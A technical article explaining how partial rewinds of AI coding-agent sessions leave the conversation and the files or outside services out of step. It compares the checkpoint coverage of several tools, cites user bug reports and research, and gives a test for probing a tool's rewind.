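# Rewinding an AI agent when its conversation and the world fall out of step

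## What a rewind restores and what it leaves behind

An AI agent is a language model joined to a program that lets it take actions such as reading files, running commands and sending messages. Many agent programs, especially those for writing software, let the user rewind all or part of a session to an earlier point. A session leaves its history in both the conversation and the files and services the agent has changed. A rewind can restore one without the other, and the agent then works from a conversation that no longer matches the state of those files and services.

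### How an agent works

The language model keeps no memory of the session from one step to the next. It works only from its *context*, the text that the program gives it at each step, made up of instructions, the user's messages, the model's own earlier output and whatever its tools have returned. Bolin (2026) describes this process in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, which covers OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. The program sends the context to the model, which produces either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the program runs the command, appends the output to the context and sends the whole text back. This can repeat for hundreds of calls before the model produces a message for the user. When the user replies, the program sends the full history again with the reply. The interface that Codex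 uses lets a program refer to an earlier response instead of resending it, but Codex doesn't use that option, so every request contains the model's full context.

Some agents seem to remember things between sessions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, does this by keeping notes in a file. When a session starts, the program copies the top of that file into the context, so the model has the memory only as text.

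The *world state* is everything the agent can read or change outside its context, including files, running processes, databases and remote services. The *workspace* is the part of the world state made up of the project's files on disk. A coding agent's work usually ends up in the world state. Bolin notes that its main output is often the code it writes or edits on the user's machine, which it only announces in its closing message.

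A program can easily shorten a conversation, because it holds the transcript and can send less of it next time. It can return a file to an earlier version only if it kept a copy. To allow both, Claude Code writes each message and tool result to a log on disk and copies a file before editing it, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. A saved copy can't undo a message that has already reached someone's inbox.

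### Old readings stay in the context

A *tool result* is the text that comes back into the context when the agent reads a file, runs a command or calls a service. It describes its subject at one moment. Liu, Fang and Qian (2026), in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, call such results snapshots, as opposed to live views, and give an exact condition for when one has gone out of date. Let $o_i$ be the result of reading some resource $R$ at step $i$, and let $C_j$ be the context at a later step $j$. Then

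$$\text{stale}(o_i, j) \iff o_i \in C_j \ \text{ and } \ o_i \neq \text{read}_j(R)$$

The old result is still in the context, but a fresh reading would return something different. In the paper's example, an agent reads a small web shop's configuration file, in which free shipping starts at an order total of 100. An edit made outside the agent's session then lowers the threshold to 50. When asked whether an order of 60 ships free, the agent answers no. This is now wrong, but it is correct on the evidence in the agent's context, which has not changed.

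Usually nothing marks an earlier reading as out of date. Liu and colleagues write that existing agent programs give the model little notice when a source changes. Files are a partial exception. According to Anthropic, Claude Code automatically adds a note to the context when a file the agent read earlier changes on disk. Its edit tool can also edit a file that has changed since the agent last read it, and Anthropic says the result then mentions the other changes. Neither mechanism covers a database row or a colleague's calendar.

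The formal condition covers only raw readings. Suppose the model had read the threshold of 100 and then written into its plan that small orders never ship free. After the edit, the plan would be as wrong as the reading, but a tool that refreshed the reading could leave the plan unchanged. Liu and colleagues name this as a limit of their repair system. The wider term *stale belief* covers anything the context implies about the world that was once true and no longer is. "Belief" here means what a reader of the context would conclude, and makes no claim about a model's inner life.

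### Checkpoints and their boundaries

A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of some part of the context, the world state or both, and a *rewind* returns a session to it. People rewind mostly because an attempt has failed. Anthropic's *Using Claude Code* advises going back to the point just after the agent read the useful files and prompting again with the lesson learned, since a long context full of dead ends makes the model perform worse. People also rewind to try a different approach from the same starting point or to get rid of a bug. Some agent programs return to a checkpoint after a crash to avoid restarting a long job from the beginning.

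No checkpoint saves everything. The *recovery boundary* separates the state a checkpoint restores from the state it leaves as it is. The term comes from *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a security study of twelve checkpoint systems for agents. Depending on the product, the boundary may enclose only the agent program's own records, the project files, or an entire virtual machine. It may not be where a user expects it. For example, a rewind can undo one of two changes made to the same folder a second apart and leave the other in place.

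### One session, rewound four ways

The following session is invented. Its agent program follows the rules Anthropic documents for Claude Code. The program makes a checkpoint before every prompt and saves the files the agent changes with its editing tools, but it does not track changes made by shell commands.

- **Prompt 1.** The user describes the project.
- **Prompt 2.** The agent lists the project folder, which contains a helper script called `retry.sh`, and reads the configuration file. The file sets the timeout to 30 seconds.
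- **Prompt 3.** The agent changes the timeout to 60 with its edit tool. It also renames `retry.sh` to `backoff.sh`, by shell command.
- **Prompt 4.** The agent runs the tests, which pass, and emails a colleague that the timeout is now 60.

The user then decides the change was a mistake and rewinds to just before prompt 3. The program offers to restore the conversation, the files or both, and the user can also close the menu without restoring either.

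| The user rewinds | What the agent believes | What is true | Where they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | Timeout is 30. The script is `retry.sh`. No email has gone out. | Timeout is 60. The script is `backoff.sh`. The colleague has an email that gives 60. | Timeout, script name, email |
| Files only | Timeout is 60, and the tests passed with the current settings. The script is `backoff.sh`. The colleague knows the current value. | Timeout is 30, and the tests ran only with 60. The script is `backoff.sh`. The colleague has an email that gives 60. | Timeout, and with it the test result and the content of the email |
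| Both | Timeout is 30. The script is `retry.sh`. No email has gone out. | Timeout is 30. The script is `backoff.sh`. The colleague has an email that gives 60. | Script name, email |
| Neither | Timeout is 60, and the tests passed. The script is `backoff.sh`. The colleague knows the current value. | The same. | Nowhere |

Three of the four rows contain a *mismatch*, a condition in which the context and the world state come from different moments and contradict each other. If the agent had only read files after prompt 2, rewinding the conversation alone would have put the context and the workspace at different moments without causing a mismatch or any harm, because every earlier reading would still be accurate.

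After the conversation-only rewind, suppose the user asks for a timeout of 20. What happens depends on how the agent goes about it. Claude Code's edit tool replaces one exact string with another, so an attempt to replace `timeout = 30` finds no such text, fails, and sends the agent back to read the file. A shell command that searches for the same text and substitutes the new value will typically find nothing, change nothing and exit without an error. The file then stays at 60, and the agent has little reason to look again. (The agent has also lost the record of the test run, but that costs nothing worse than running the tests a second time.)

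The case in the files-only row is more dangerous than it looks because the context contains a genuine report of passing tests, but the rewind has since replaced the file they ran on. Wu and colleagues describe a similar case with higher stakes, in which an agent patches a security hole, tests the patched file and records the success. A rewind then restores the unpatched file but leaves the conversation at its later point, so the agent may submit the vulnerable file without repeating the patch or the tests.

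Restoring both the conversation and the files still leaves some of the agent's actions in place. The coding tool Kiro restores the two together so that the agent's understanding matches the files, according to its documentation. This works exactly for the configuration file in the example, where the context and the disk both have 30. The script stays renamed because a shell command renamed it. The email stays sent, and Anthropic states explicitly that a checkpoint cannot cover actions on remote systems. The renamed script is the milder problem, because the agent will get an error the first time it tries to open `retry.sh`. The agent may never learn about the email, since ordinary work on the project would not lead it to the colleague's inbox. If the user now asks for a timeout of 45 and a notice to the team, the colleague will get a second email that does not mention the first.

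The email is an *external effect*, a change made outside the recovery boundary. In this program so is the rename, even though the script is in the same folder as the configuration file. Rewinding only the files leaves the agent better informed about these two changes than rewinding both the files and the conversation, because the longer conversation still records that they happened. Restoring more of the session can therefore change which facts the agent gets wrong without making its beliefs more accurate overall.

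### The general form

All the rows fit one expression. Wu and colleagues model an agent system as a set of parts, each with its own history, surrounded by an outside world that never rewinds. In a simplified version of their notation, a session after a rewind is

$$X = (K_c,\ U_u,\ W_r)$$

A rewind returns the parts inside the recovery boundary, $K$, to $c$, the time of the checkpoint. The parts of the agent system that the checkpoint does not cover, $U$, are each at some other time $u$. The outside world, $W$, stays at $r$, the moment of the rewind. In the example, restoring both the conversation and the files puts the conversation and the configuration file in $K$, the script's name in $U$ and the colleague's inbox in $W$. After a files-only rewind, the conversation is in $U$ instead.

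The time $u$ can be before or after the checkpoint. It is usually after, because the uncovered part kept running and is now ahead of everything restored. For example, if a development server started at prompt 3 read the timeout only at launch, it would go on using 60 after the file had returned to 30. But an uncovered part can also fall back to a time before the checkpoint. Wu and colleagues describe an agent that validates a deployment file and records the validation in its own saved state, while the file sits in a temporary workspace outside the checkpoint. After a crash, the system rebuilds the workspace from its original template, and the agent resumes with a valid record of having checked a file that is no longer there.

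Such gaps are common, at least under test conditions. The same researchers ran 347 benchmark tasks on each of five agent systems and restored one randomly chosen checkpoint per run. In 67.2 percent of the 1,735 runs, they found internal state that the checkpoint did not cover, that was at a different version after the restore, and that could affect the task. This figure counts opportunities for error, not runs that went wrong. One of the five systems, E2B, showed no such state because its snapshots include the files, memory and running processes of the whole machine on which the agent's tools run. This empties $U$ for the machine itself but leaves $W$ unchanged, so even a checkpoint that covered all internal state would return the agent to a world that had changed since the checkpoint.

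Wu and colleagues propose that a particular $X$ is sound when everything carried across the rewind is consistent with some valid session that ran without one. For the internal parts, they add that if one part reflects an event, the others must reflect whatever that event depended on. Both one-sided rewinds in the example fail this requirement. Restoring only the files leaves the test result in the conversation but removes the edit that the tests ran on. Restoring only the conversation leaves the edit on disk but removes the request that produced it. Restoring both meets the requirement for the timeout but not for the script. The email needs a different check, because an agent with a timeout of 30 and no email in its record is in an ordinary state. The problem arises at the next step, when the agent sends the email as a first notice and the colleague receives it as a second.

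## Finding out what a rewind covers in a given tool

Even two commands in the same product can undo different changes. Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the terminal, has both `/rewind` and `/restore`. If a shell command has changed a project file, `/restore` undoes the change but `/rewind` doesn't. Vendors document most of these differences, but their pages can be out of date, and bugs in some products have made a rewind look more complete than it was.

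Wu and colleagues found that a checkpoint covers the program's own records, the project's files or a whole machine. The coverage depends on how the tool makes the checkpoint.

### Checkpoints of the program's own records

LangGraph and CrewAI are frameworks, code libraries that developers use to build their own agents. In LangGraph, the developer lays out the agent's work as a graph. Each node performs an operation, such as calling the language model or a tool, and LangGraph runs the nodes in rounds called supersteps. It saves a checkpoint at the end of every superstep, according to the documentation from LangChain, the company behind it. Wu and colleagues report that each checkpoint holds the messages so far, any intermediate results and the nodes due to run next. A graph that runs node A and then node B produces one checkpoint after the input, one after A and one after B.

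To go back, the developer restarts the graph from one of these checkpoints. LangGraph reuses the saved results of the earlier nodes and reruns the later ones, including their requests to outside services, so a later node that already sent an email will send it again. The old history stays in storage. LangChain points out that `update_state`, the function for changing a past checkpoint, doesn't roll anything back but adds a new checkpoint that branches off from the old one. If a node is itself a smaller graph, LangGraph by default treats it as a single step, so the developer can't return to a checkpoint inside it.

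CrewAI organises several agents into a "crew" that works through a list of tasks. By default, it writes a checkpoint each time a task finishes, containing the crew's configuration, the agents' memory, the progress so far and the output of each task. After a restore, CrewAI skips the finished tasks and runs the rest using the saved outputs. If an automatic checkpoint fails to write, CrewAI logs the failure and carries on, so the latest checkpoint may be older than the developer expects.

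Neither framework saves the project's files. A CrewAI restore can also lose guardrails, which are tests that a task's output must pass. CrewAI saves guardrails written as plain text but not those written as functions, so function guardrails do not run after a restore. CrewAI warns about this when it writes the checkpoint, which may be long before anyone restores from it.

### Checkpoints of the project's files

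Coding agents save project files in one of two ways. The simpler way is to back up individual files, as Claude Code does before its edit tool changes them. On a rewind, the program writes the copies back and deletes any files the agent created. The Kiro editor also backs up individual files, according to Kiro's *Checkpoints and rewind*. This method misses changes made by shell commands because the program has no list of the files a command will change, whereas a call to an edit tool names its file.

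The other way uses Git, a program that saves versions, or commits, of a folder. The agent program keeps a second, hidden Git repository outside the project, often called a shadow repository, and commits the project folder to it. Restoring a commit returns the folder to its saved state, no matter who or what has changed it since, and doesn't affect the user's own Git history. Cline is a coding agent that runs inside a code editor. Its *Checkpoints* describes a commit after every tool use, including shell commands. These commits also cover files that the user's own repository doesn't track. If Cline changes three files in a row, the user gets three checkpoints, while Claude Code would make one for the whole prompt.

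When a rewind goes wrong, restoring backups of individual files tends to leave changes the user wanted gone, while restoring a snapshot of the whole folder tends to remove work the user wanted to keep.

GitHub's terminal agent, Copilot CLI, has moved from restoring the entire workspace to restoring only the files Copilot changed. The rewind GitHub documented in June 2026 worked only in a Git repository with at least one commit. It reverted the user's manual edits along with the agent's changes and deleted every file created since the snapshot. The version documented by September works in any folder, skips any file whose contents no longer match what Copilot last wrote, and lets the user choose to leave files unchanged. The September page still carries the old warning that a rewind reverts manual edits, which contradicts its own step-by-step description. The warning is probably a leftover,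 because its wording is identical to the June page's and the step-by-step description follows the new rule.

Copilot CLI's rewind skips files that no longer match what Copilot wrote. If the user's editor reformats each file after the agent changes it, the rewind would skip those files and leave the agent's changes in place. Kiro restores its copy regardless, and warns that the formatter's changes and any manual edits to that file will be lost.

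Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, combines a shadow repository with a similar rule. Its checkpoints are off by default. When a user turns them on, Hermes makes one before its file tools write anything and before certain destructive shell commands, such as `rm`, `mv` and `sed -i` (which edits a file in place). According to Nous Research's *Checkpoints and /rollback*, the `/rollback` command restores only files whose contents match what Hermes last wrote. Hermes records only what its file tools write, so `/rollback` should treat a change made by `sed -i` as the user's own edit and keep it, even though Hermes made a checkpoint just before the command ran. Nous Research doesn't discuss this case. `/rollback` lists the files it kept, so a user would notice the change there and could add `--all` to restore everything.

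`/rollback` also undoes the last turn of the conversation. Nous Research says this makes the agent's context match the restored files, which is true if the checkpoint is one turn old. If the files go back five turns, four of those turns stay in the context.

Gemini CLI has two ways to rewind. Google's *Rewind* describes a menu that restores the conversation, the files or both, but reverts only file changes made by the agent's edit tools. The other is a checkpointing feature that is off by default. According to Google's *Checkpointing*, each time the user approves a file change, this feature saves the conversation, a shadow commit of the project and the pending tool call. `/restore` brings back all three, and the agent proposes the same tool call again.

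Command names are a poor guide to what a rewind covers. In Claude Code and Gemini CLI, `/rewind` can restore files, but in Kiro's command-line tool it starts a new conversation from an earlier turn and leaves files unchanged. In Hermes, `/undo` rewinds only the conversation, while in Docker's agent it changes only files on disk, according to Docker's *Snapshots*.

### Snapshots of a whole machine

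E2B rents out sandboxes, isolated cloud machines in which an agent can run programs. A snapshot of a sandbox includes its memory and running processes, so a server that was halfway through a job continues from that point after a restore. The application has to request each snapshot. According to E2B's *Sandbox snapshots*, taking one briefly pauses the machine and drops its open connections.

To roll back, the application starts a new machine from the snapshot, while the original keeps running unchanged until something stops it. If the failed attempt left behind a script that calls an outside service every minute, the calls will continue unless the developer also shuts down the old machine. The snapshot may also contain none of the conversation, because many applications run the agent loop on their own server and use the sandbox only for tools.

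E2B also offers a lighter version that saves only the disk. The files survive, but the machine reboots and every process has to start again.

### The documented coverage side by side

The following comparison of ten checkpoint features is based on the vendors' documentation and Wu and colleagues' descriptions. MCP (Model Context Protocol) is a standard for connecting agents to outside tools.

| Tool | What it saves | When | What the user can restore | What it leaves out |
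|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Messages, intermediate results, next nodes | After each superstep | Any checkpoint, to replay or branch from | Project files, processes |
| CrewAI | Task progress, outputs, agent memory | After each task, by default | Any checkpoint, to resume or branch from | Project files, processes, guardrails written as functions |
| Claude Code | Files its edit tools change; conversation | Each prompt | Files, conversation or both | Most shell changes, subagent edits and outside edits; linked files |
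| Kiro editor | Files its built-in tools change; conversation | Each prompt | Both together; files alone for the latest turn | Changes by shell commands and MCP tools |
| Copilot CLI (September 2026) | Files Copilot changes; conversation | Each prompt | Conversation, or both | Files over 10 MB, turns that change over 500 files, files altered since |
| Gemini CLI, `/rewind` | Files its edit tools change; conversation | Each prompt | Files, conversation or both | Shell changes, manual edits |
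| Gemini CLI, `/restore` | All project files, conversation, pending tool call | Before an approved file change | All together | Files outside the project, processes |
| Cline | All project files; conversation | After each tool use | Files, conversation or both | Files outside the project, processes |
| Hermes | Project files up to 10 MB each | Before file edits and listed commands, once per turn and folder | Files with the last turn, or a single file | Nested Git repositories, work inside containers |
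| E2B | Disk, memory, processes | When the application asks | A new machine from the snapshot | Everything outside the machine |

### Claude Code in detail

The rewind menu in Claude Code lists every prompt in the session and can offer two kinds of summary as well as restore options. The options to restore files appear only if the program has tracked file changes it can revert, so the menu indicates whether a rewind can restore any files. If the agent has just moved ten files by shell command and the menu offers to restore only the conversation, the program has no copies of those files to put back.

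Claude Code keeps file snapshots for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session. After 130 prompts, it has deleted the snapshots that only the first 30 checkpoints needed, except the first snapshot of each file, which the VS Code extension uses to show what the session has changed. Claude Code also deletes a session's snapshots about 30 days after it last saved one, a period the user can change with the `cleanupPeriodDays` setting. Rewinding to a checkpoint without its snapshots can fail with the message "No files were restored".

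Besides shell commands, Anthropic lists subagents, outside edits and linked files as exceptions to the coverage. Subagents, which the main agent starts to do part of a job, use the same edit tools, but a rewind usually doesn't restore the files they changed. It does restore files changed by a forked skill, a packaged set of instructions that runs in its own context, but only if the skill runs in the foreground. Forked skills run in the background by default. A user who asks for a large refactoring may not notice that the agent gave half of it to subagents. Anthropic recommends using Git to revert subagents' edits.

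Rewinding in Claude Code normally doesn't cover changes that the user makes by hand or that come from another session, unless they affect a file the current session has also edited. The same exception applies to shell commands in the Claude Agent SDK, a kit for building programs on top of Claude Code. According to Anthropic, rewinding there doesn't undo a `sed -i` change to a file unless an edit tool had modified that file in the main conversation.

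So coverage depends on the file. Suppose the agent has used its edit tool on `config.toml` but never on `deploy.sh`, and then runs one shell command that changes a port number in both. A rewind would return `config.toml` to the old port and leave `deploy.sh` with the new one. The project would then be in a state it was never in during the session.

Linked files are the last exception. A symbolic link points to a file stored elsewhere, and a hard link is a second name for the same file on disk. Both turn up in ordinary projects, for example when the package manager pnpm links shared code into place. Claude Code skips linked files when it rewinds and displays a warning with the number skipped. It logs their names only if the user turned on debug logging before the restore. The SDK's rewind has skipped linked files only since version 2.1.216. Earlier versions wrote and deleted through the links,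 which could affect files outside the project.

A more basic difference between the SDK and the menu is that the SDK's rewind function, `rewindFiles()`, restores files but leaves the conversation as it is. Any program that calls it therefore risks the files-only mismatch unless the developer also deals with the conversation. The function returns a count of the files it skipped, and a program that ignores this count could wrongly report that every file was restored.

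### Rewinds that did less than they showed

Documentation describes what a rewind should do, but users of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, have reported on its forum that some rewinds restored only half of what they appeared to.

In one group of reports, rewinding reverted the conversation but not the files. The clearest is *Chat Checkpoints don't revert code properly*, in which a user of Cursor 2.5.25 clicked undo after the agent had edited a file, and the messages disappeared but the edit stayed. A staff member confirmed this as a known bug in how Cursor displays changes. When the editor fails to show a change for review, the buttons for keeping or undoing it are missing, and reverting to a checkpoint breaks as well. The staff member advised users to make a Git commit before any large piece of agent work until the bug is fixed. The opening post of *Keep / Undo buttons missing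 and “Discard to checkpoint” not reverting changes*, which staff treat as the main thread on the problem, describes the bug as intermittent.

Some older reports look similar, but each comes from a single user. In *Rollback to checkpoint stop working?* (July 2025), a user of version 1.3 wrote that the chat went back but the code did not, and wondered whether they had made a mistake. A month later, in *'Restore Checkpoint' permanently destroys change history*, another user tried to undo a rewind and got back the chat but not the files, although the dialog had said the rewind could be undone. In *Cursor restore doesn't work*, a third user complained that Cursor failed to revert all of its changes in long chats. Staff replied that they had finished some work to make rollbacks more stable, which suggests that they knew of problems but doesn't confirm this one.

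There is better evidence for the reverse failure. In *Reverting changes does not reset the context*, a user of a January 2026 build spent much of a session chasing a bug, then rewound to the prompt where the hunt had started and asked only for some log messages to be cleaned up. The files reverted correctly, but the agent resumed the bug hunt, though nothing before that prompt mentioned it. Staff first suggested workarounds that didn't address the complaint, then agreed that the context should have reset with the files and called the behaviour a design bug.

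Users of Google's app builder describe the same problem. At least two people in *Restore Checkpoint in App Builder* say that the code goes back but the model still acts as if the undone changes are there. One needed several attempts to work out what was happening. Another user reports in *When reverting to a previous version, clearing the context history* that discarded instructions kept affecting the model's work even after they asked it to forget them. In these exchanges, Google has asked for details but has not confirmed a fault. The second report is also an impression of the model's behaviour, which is harder to verify than the contents of a file.

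A missing restore button isn't always a bug. In *Restore Checkpoint not an option*, Cursor staff explain that Cursor deliberately leaves the button out for cloud agents, because their changes happen on a remote machine, and that a local chat has no checkpoint if the agent hasn't edited any files.

### Places where undone work survives

Text from undone turns can still reach the model after both the files and the visible messages have gone back. In another Cursor case, *Turn revert is "leaking" reverted changes into turn!*, a user rejected the agent's work, which had a test-driven structure, and went back to reword the request. The agent then reacted to the removal of that structure, which existed only in the deleted turn. When the user asked how it knew, the model replied that an attachment to the new prompt listed the user's recent edits, and that the revert appeared there as if the user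 had deleted the code by hand. A model's account of its own inputs is weak evidence, but staff confirmed that information from reverted changes can leak through these attachments.

Memory files may also carry information past a rewind. Suppose Claude Code notes in its memory file during prompt 8 that the project uses a new database, and the user then rewinds only the conversation to prompt 5. This leaves files alone, so the note stays and a later session will load it. Anthropic's list of exceptions doesn't mention the memory file, and whether a rewind that includes files would restore it needs testing. Replit, a service for building apps with an agent, lists the agent's memory among the contents of a checkpoint, but Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* leaves it out of the list of what a rollback restores.

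A tool may not restore everything it saves, so it matters to ask about each separately. In Replit, every checkpoint includes the contents of the development database, but a rollback leaves that database unchanged unless the user ticks an extra option. The production database, which serves real users, has its own restore procedure. A user who relies on the description of a checkpoint as a "complete snapshot" could return the code to last week and leave it running against this week's tables.

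When a conversation gets too long, most agent programs replace the older part with a summary. If the user then rewinds to a point within the summarised part, a program that kept only the summary would have to leave in the later turns it describes. Gemini CLI avoids this by rebuilding the history from the stored session. The two summary options in Claude Code's rewind menu shorten the context but leave the files alone, and the original messages stay in the transcript, where the agent can still look them up. These options therefore don't fully remove a bad attempt, though a user might choose one for that purpose.

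### Probing an unfamiliar tool

A small test in a scratch folder will show most of what a tool's rewind covers. Each change should go into its own file, because a tool that saves individual files may undo a shell change in a file that the edit tool has also changed.

1. Create a Git repository with four text files, `tool.txt`, `shell.txt`, `sub.txt` and `hand.txt`. Write the word "before" in each and commit them. If the tool's checkpoints are off by default, turn them on.
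2. Start the agent there and ask it to read all four files.
3. In a new prompt, tell the agent that the code word is "heron". Ask it to change "before" to "after" in `tool.txt` with its edit tool, in `shell.txt` with a shell command and in `sub.txt` through a subagent. Check in the session that it used the method you asked for. Then change `hand.txt` yourself in a text editor.
4. Rewind to just before that prompt and restore both the files and the conversation, if the tool allows it.
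5. Run `git diff` in a separate terminal. Any file that still contains "after" was outside the boundary.
6. Ask the agent for the code word and the contents of the four files, and tell it not to open anything. Then ask for the code word again in a new session.

With Claude Code, `tool.txt` should return to "before" and the other three should keep "after". With Cline, all four should go back, including the manual edit, which the user might have preferred to keep. If the agent answers "heron" in step 6, the undone turn is still reaching the model. If the word turns up only in the new session, it may have come from a memory file. If the word doesn't appear, the undone turn may still be in the model's context. Displaying the full context, where the tool allows it, is a more reliable check.

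It helps to repeat the test for each option in the rewind menu. In a second round, you can have the agent edit a file with its edit tool, then change another line of the same file by hand. When you rewind, Kiro should discard your line, and Copilot CLI should skip the file and keep both changes. You can also have the agent start a server or write to a file outside the folder before you rewind. It's worth running the test again after updates, since Copilot CLI's treatment of manual edits reversed between June and September 2026.

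## What the agent wrongly believes after a partial rewind

Rewinding only the conversation leaves the agent's context older than its files, so the agent thinks the files are still in their old state. Rewinding only the files leaves its context newer, so it remembers changes that no longer exist. The developer odysseus0 describes both errors in *AI Agent State Synchronization*. The model's reasoning can be sound in both cases. How much goes wrong depends mostly on whether the agent rereads the files in its next few steps.

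### The conversation goes back and the files stay

In the running example, the user rewinds the conversation to just before prompt 3 and keeps the files. The agent's context shows a timeout of 30 and a script called `retry.sh`, but on disk the timeout is 60 and the script is called `backoff.sh`. The agent made both changes, but the turns in which it made them are no longer in its context, so it will treat the changes as someone else's.

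If the agent opens the configuration file, it finds a timeout of 60 that it can't explain. It may assume the user changed the value and leave it alone, which would be fine. It may also take the 60 for a mistake. If the project's README still gives the timeout as 30, for example, the agent could "correct" the configuration file to match while tidying up, and so reverse a change the user had decided to keep. People often rewind only the conversation because they like the code and want to clear out a cluttered discussion, so these corrections tend to undo finished work.

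If the agent doesn't open the file, it keeps using the old reading, so when the user asks it to document the settings, it writes 30.

The agent may also do the same work twice. Suppose it added the line `retries = 5` under a `[network]` heading at prompt 3. When the user repeats the request, the agent relies on its earlier reading of the file, which lacks that line, and adds it again. Claude Code makes a repeat quite likely because, according to Anthropic, restoring a conversation also puts the original prompt back into the input field, ready to edit and send. A prompt such as "raise the timeout from 30 to 60" then reinforces the outdated reading, since both give 30 as the current value.

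Running processes cause a similar problem. Anthropic writes that a background command started by the main conversation runs until it exits, someone stops it or it reaches its time limit, and that commands in a local terminal session have no time limit. A development server started by an undone prompt will therefore probably keep running after the rewind. The agent has no record of that server, so it tries to start one and gets an error because the port is in use. If it then chooses another port, the project has two servers, and the older one may be running with old settings.

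The user can usually prevent these mistakes by telling the agent that the files are ahead of the conversation, but only if the user knows this. In the Cursor bug that staff confirmed in *Chat Checkpoints don't revert code properly*, the chat looked reverted while the files kept the agent's edits, so a user could be as wrong about the files as the agent.

### The files go back and the conversation stays

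After a files-only rewind, the context still contains the edit, the passing tests and the email, but the timeout in the configuration file is back at 30. The agent will build on an edit that no longer exists. If the user asks for an overall deadline of twice the timeout, it will write 120 instead of 60.

If the undone edit created a code file, the rewind deletes the file, and any later code that imports it fails the first time it runs. If the edit only changed how an existing function behaves, later code that calls the function still runs, but the function behaves as it did before the edit.

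The agent may also try to undo changes that the user has already undone. In a feature request, *Give The Agent Context About Reversions (undos)*, a Cursor user writes that when they revert the agent's changes and ask for a different approach, the agent believes it has to remove the changes itself. It tries to do so by hand and fails, because the files no longer match the versions in its context. The user finds it annoying to explain each time that the changes are already gone, and asks Cursor to tell the model, preferably near the end of the context. They write that Claude Opus 4.5 never seems to know that they have been reverted. This is one person's report, but the behaviour makes sense because the agent's context shows the old approach in place and the user asking for a new one.

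A successful attempt to undo by hand can do more harm than a failed one, which wastes a few steps. For example, the agent might run `git restore` on the configuration file, which puts back the last committed version without warning. If the user had edited that file before the session and not yet committed the change, the command erases their edit, even though the rewind had correctly preserved it.

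The agent can also be wrong about what the user wants, because the abandoned task is still in its context, often as the most recent and most detailed thing there. That probably explains the case in *Reverting changes does not reset the context*, where the files were restored correctly but the agent kept looking for a bug that the user had stopped pursuing.

### Conclusions that outlive their evidence

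After a files-only rewind, the most dangerous sentence in the context is the report that the tests passed. That result came from a test run that depended on the configuration file, the code, the test files and whatever else it loaded, not from reading a file.

The condition that Liu and colleagues give for a stale reading can be extended to cover such results. Suppose a conclusion $c$ rests on readings $o_1, \dots, o_n$ of the resources $R_1, \dots, R_n$. At a later step $j$, the conclusion still has its support only if every one of those resources is unchanged:

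$$\text{supported}(c, j) \iff o_k = \text{read}_j(R_k) \ \text{ for all } k = 1, \dots, n$$

If the tests load 40 files and a rewind changes one, what the agent read in the other 39 is still accurate, but the earlier test result no longer shows that the tests pass. They might also pass with a timeout of 30, but nobody knows until someone runs them again.

An unsupported conclusion is harder to catch than an outdated reading. A reading usually comes with its file's name, so a program can compare the text in the context with the text on disk. It can't do this for the line "12 passed", which doesn't name the files that the run depended on. The agent will also often correct an outdated reading by opening the file again before changing it, whereas a passing test gives it a reason not to look. And the agent usually repeats the test result, perhaps in its closing message, a plan or a commit message,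 so correcting the original output leaves the copies in place.

A conversation-only rewind leaves the agent with fewer wrong beliefs, since it removes the conclusions drawn in the undone turns, but conclusions from before the checkpoint survive. If the agent had concluded at prompt 2 that no other script depended on the timeout, that conclusion would stay in the context even after later edits had made it wrong.

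An experiment in *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) measures how strongly an agent's own outdated conclusions affect its actions. Two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, worked as agents in a simulated file system. The agent had to move every unlocked log file to an archive and never touch a locked one. It saw the state of every lock at the start. During the episode, a background job reversed the lock on a random file and announced which file, but not its new state. The agent could always work out the current state from its context by counting the reversals.

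The researchers found points at which the agent had correctly noted that a file was unlocked, then announced one more reversal, which locked it. When the models had to act without reasoning first, Qwen3-8B still tried to move the locked file in 31 of 75 cases and Qwen3.5-9B in 17 of 75. Qwen3-8B did better with no notes than with an outdated one. When the researchers left only the agent's commands and their results, it made the mistake in 10 cases instead of 31.

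Letting the model reason before acting helped, but Qwen3-8B still tried to move the locked file in 21 cases. In all of them, an earlier lock on the same file had been reversed, and the model reasoned that the file was unlocked. It apparently had trouble telling the announcements apart. In a rerun, numbering them and adding a sentence saying each was a separate event cut the errors from 26 to 13. A file that the agent has edited, rewound and edited again may cause the same confusion, but nobody has tested that.

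The study also shows that the models rely on the last written value they saw. The researchers asked each model whether a file was locked and measured how well its answers separated locked files from unlocked ones. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing, and anything below 0.5 is worse than guessing. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B scored 0.99 when the last written value was still correct and 0.28 when later reversals had made it wrong. Qwen3.5-9B's score fell from 0.85 to 0.56. When the models reasoned before answering, Qwen3-8B's score on the outdated values rose to 0.77, but Qwen3.5-9B's stayed at 0.56.

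Both models are much smaller than those behind commercial coding agents, and larger models may be much better at this kind of counting. But these models were told each time something had changed. After a partial rewind, an agent may not be told, and then reasoning can't help because the context contains no evidence of the change.

### Mismatches that show themselves and mismatches that don't

Whether an agent notices a mismatch depends largely on which tool it uses next. The following table continues the running example, including the additions above.

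| After which rewind | What the agent does | What happens | Does the mismatch show? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either | Replaces the exact text of the timeout line it remembers | The tool finds no such text and the edit fails | Yes |
| Either | Changes a different line in the configuration file with the same tool | The edit works; Claude Code's result mentions other changes | Partly |
| Conversation only | Opens `retry.sh` | "No such file" | Yes |
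| Conversation only | Adds `retries = 5` again under `[network]` | The heading is still there, so the edit works and the line appears twice | Only if something rejects the duplicate |
| Either | Writes out the whole configuration file from memory | The tool replaces the file | No |
| Files only | Skips the tests because they passed | Nothing | No |
| Either | Answers a question about the timeout from its context | It gives the wrong value | No |

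An edit tool that requires an exact match provides the best protection, because the agent has to quote the old text before it can replace it. This checks the agent's memory of the quoted text, but not of the rest of the file.

Writing out the whole file involves no such check. After a conversation-only rewind, the agent writes the file as it was at prompt 2, which removes the 60 the user kept. After a files-only rewind, it writes the file with the 60 in it, which brings back the change the user undid. In both cases the tool reports success.

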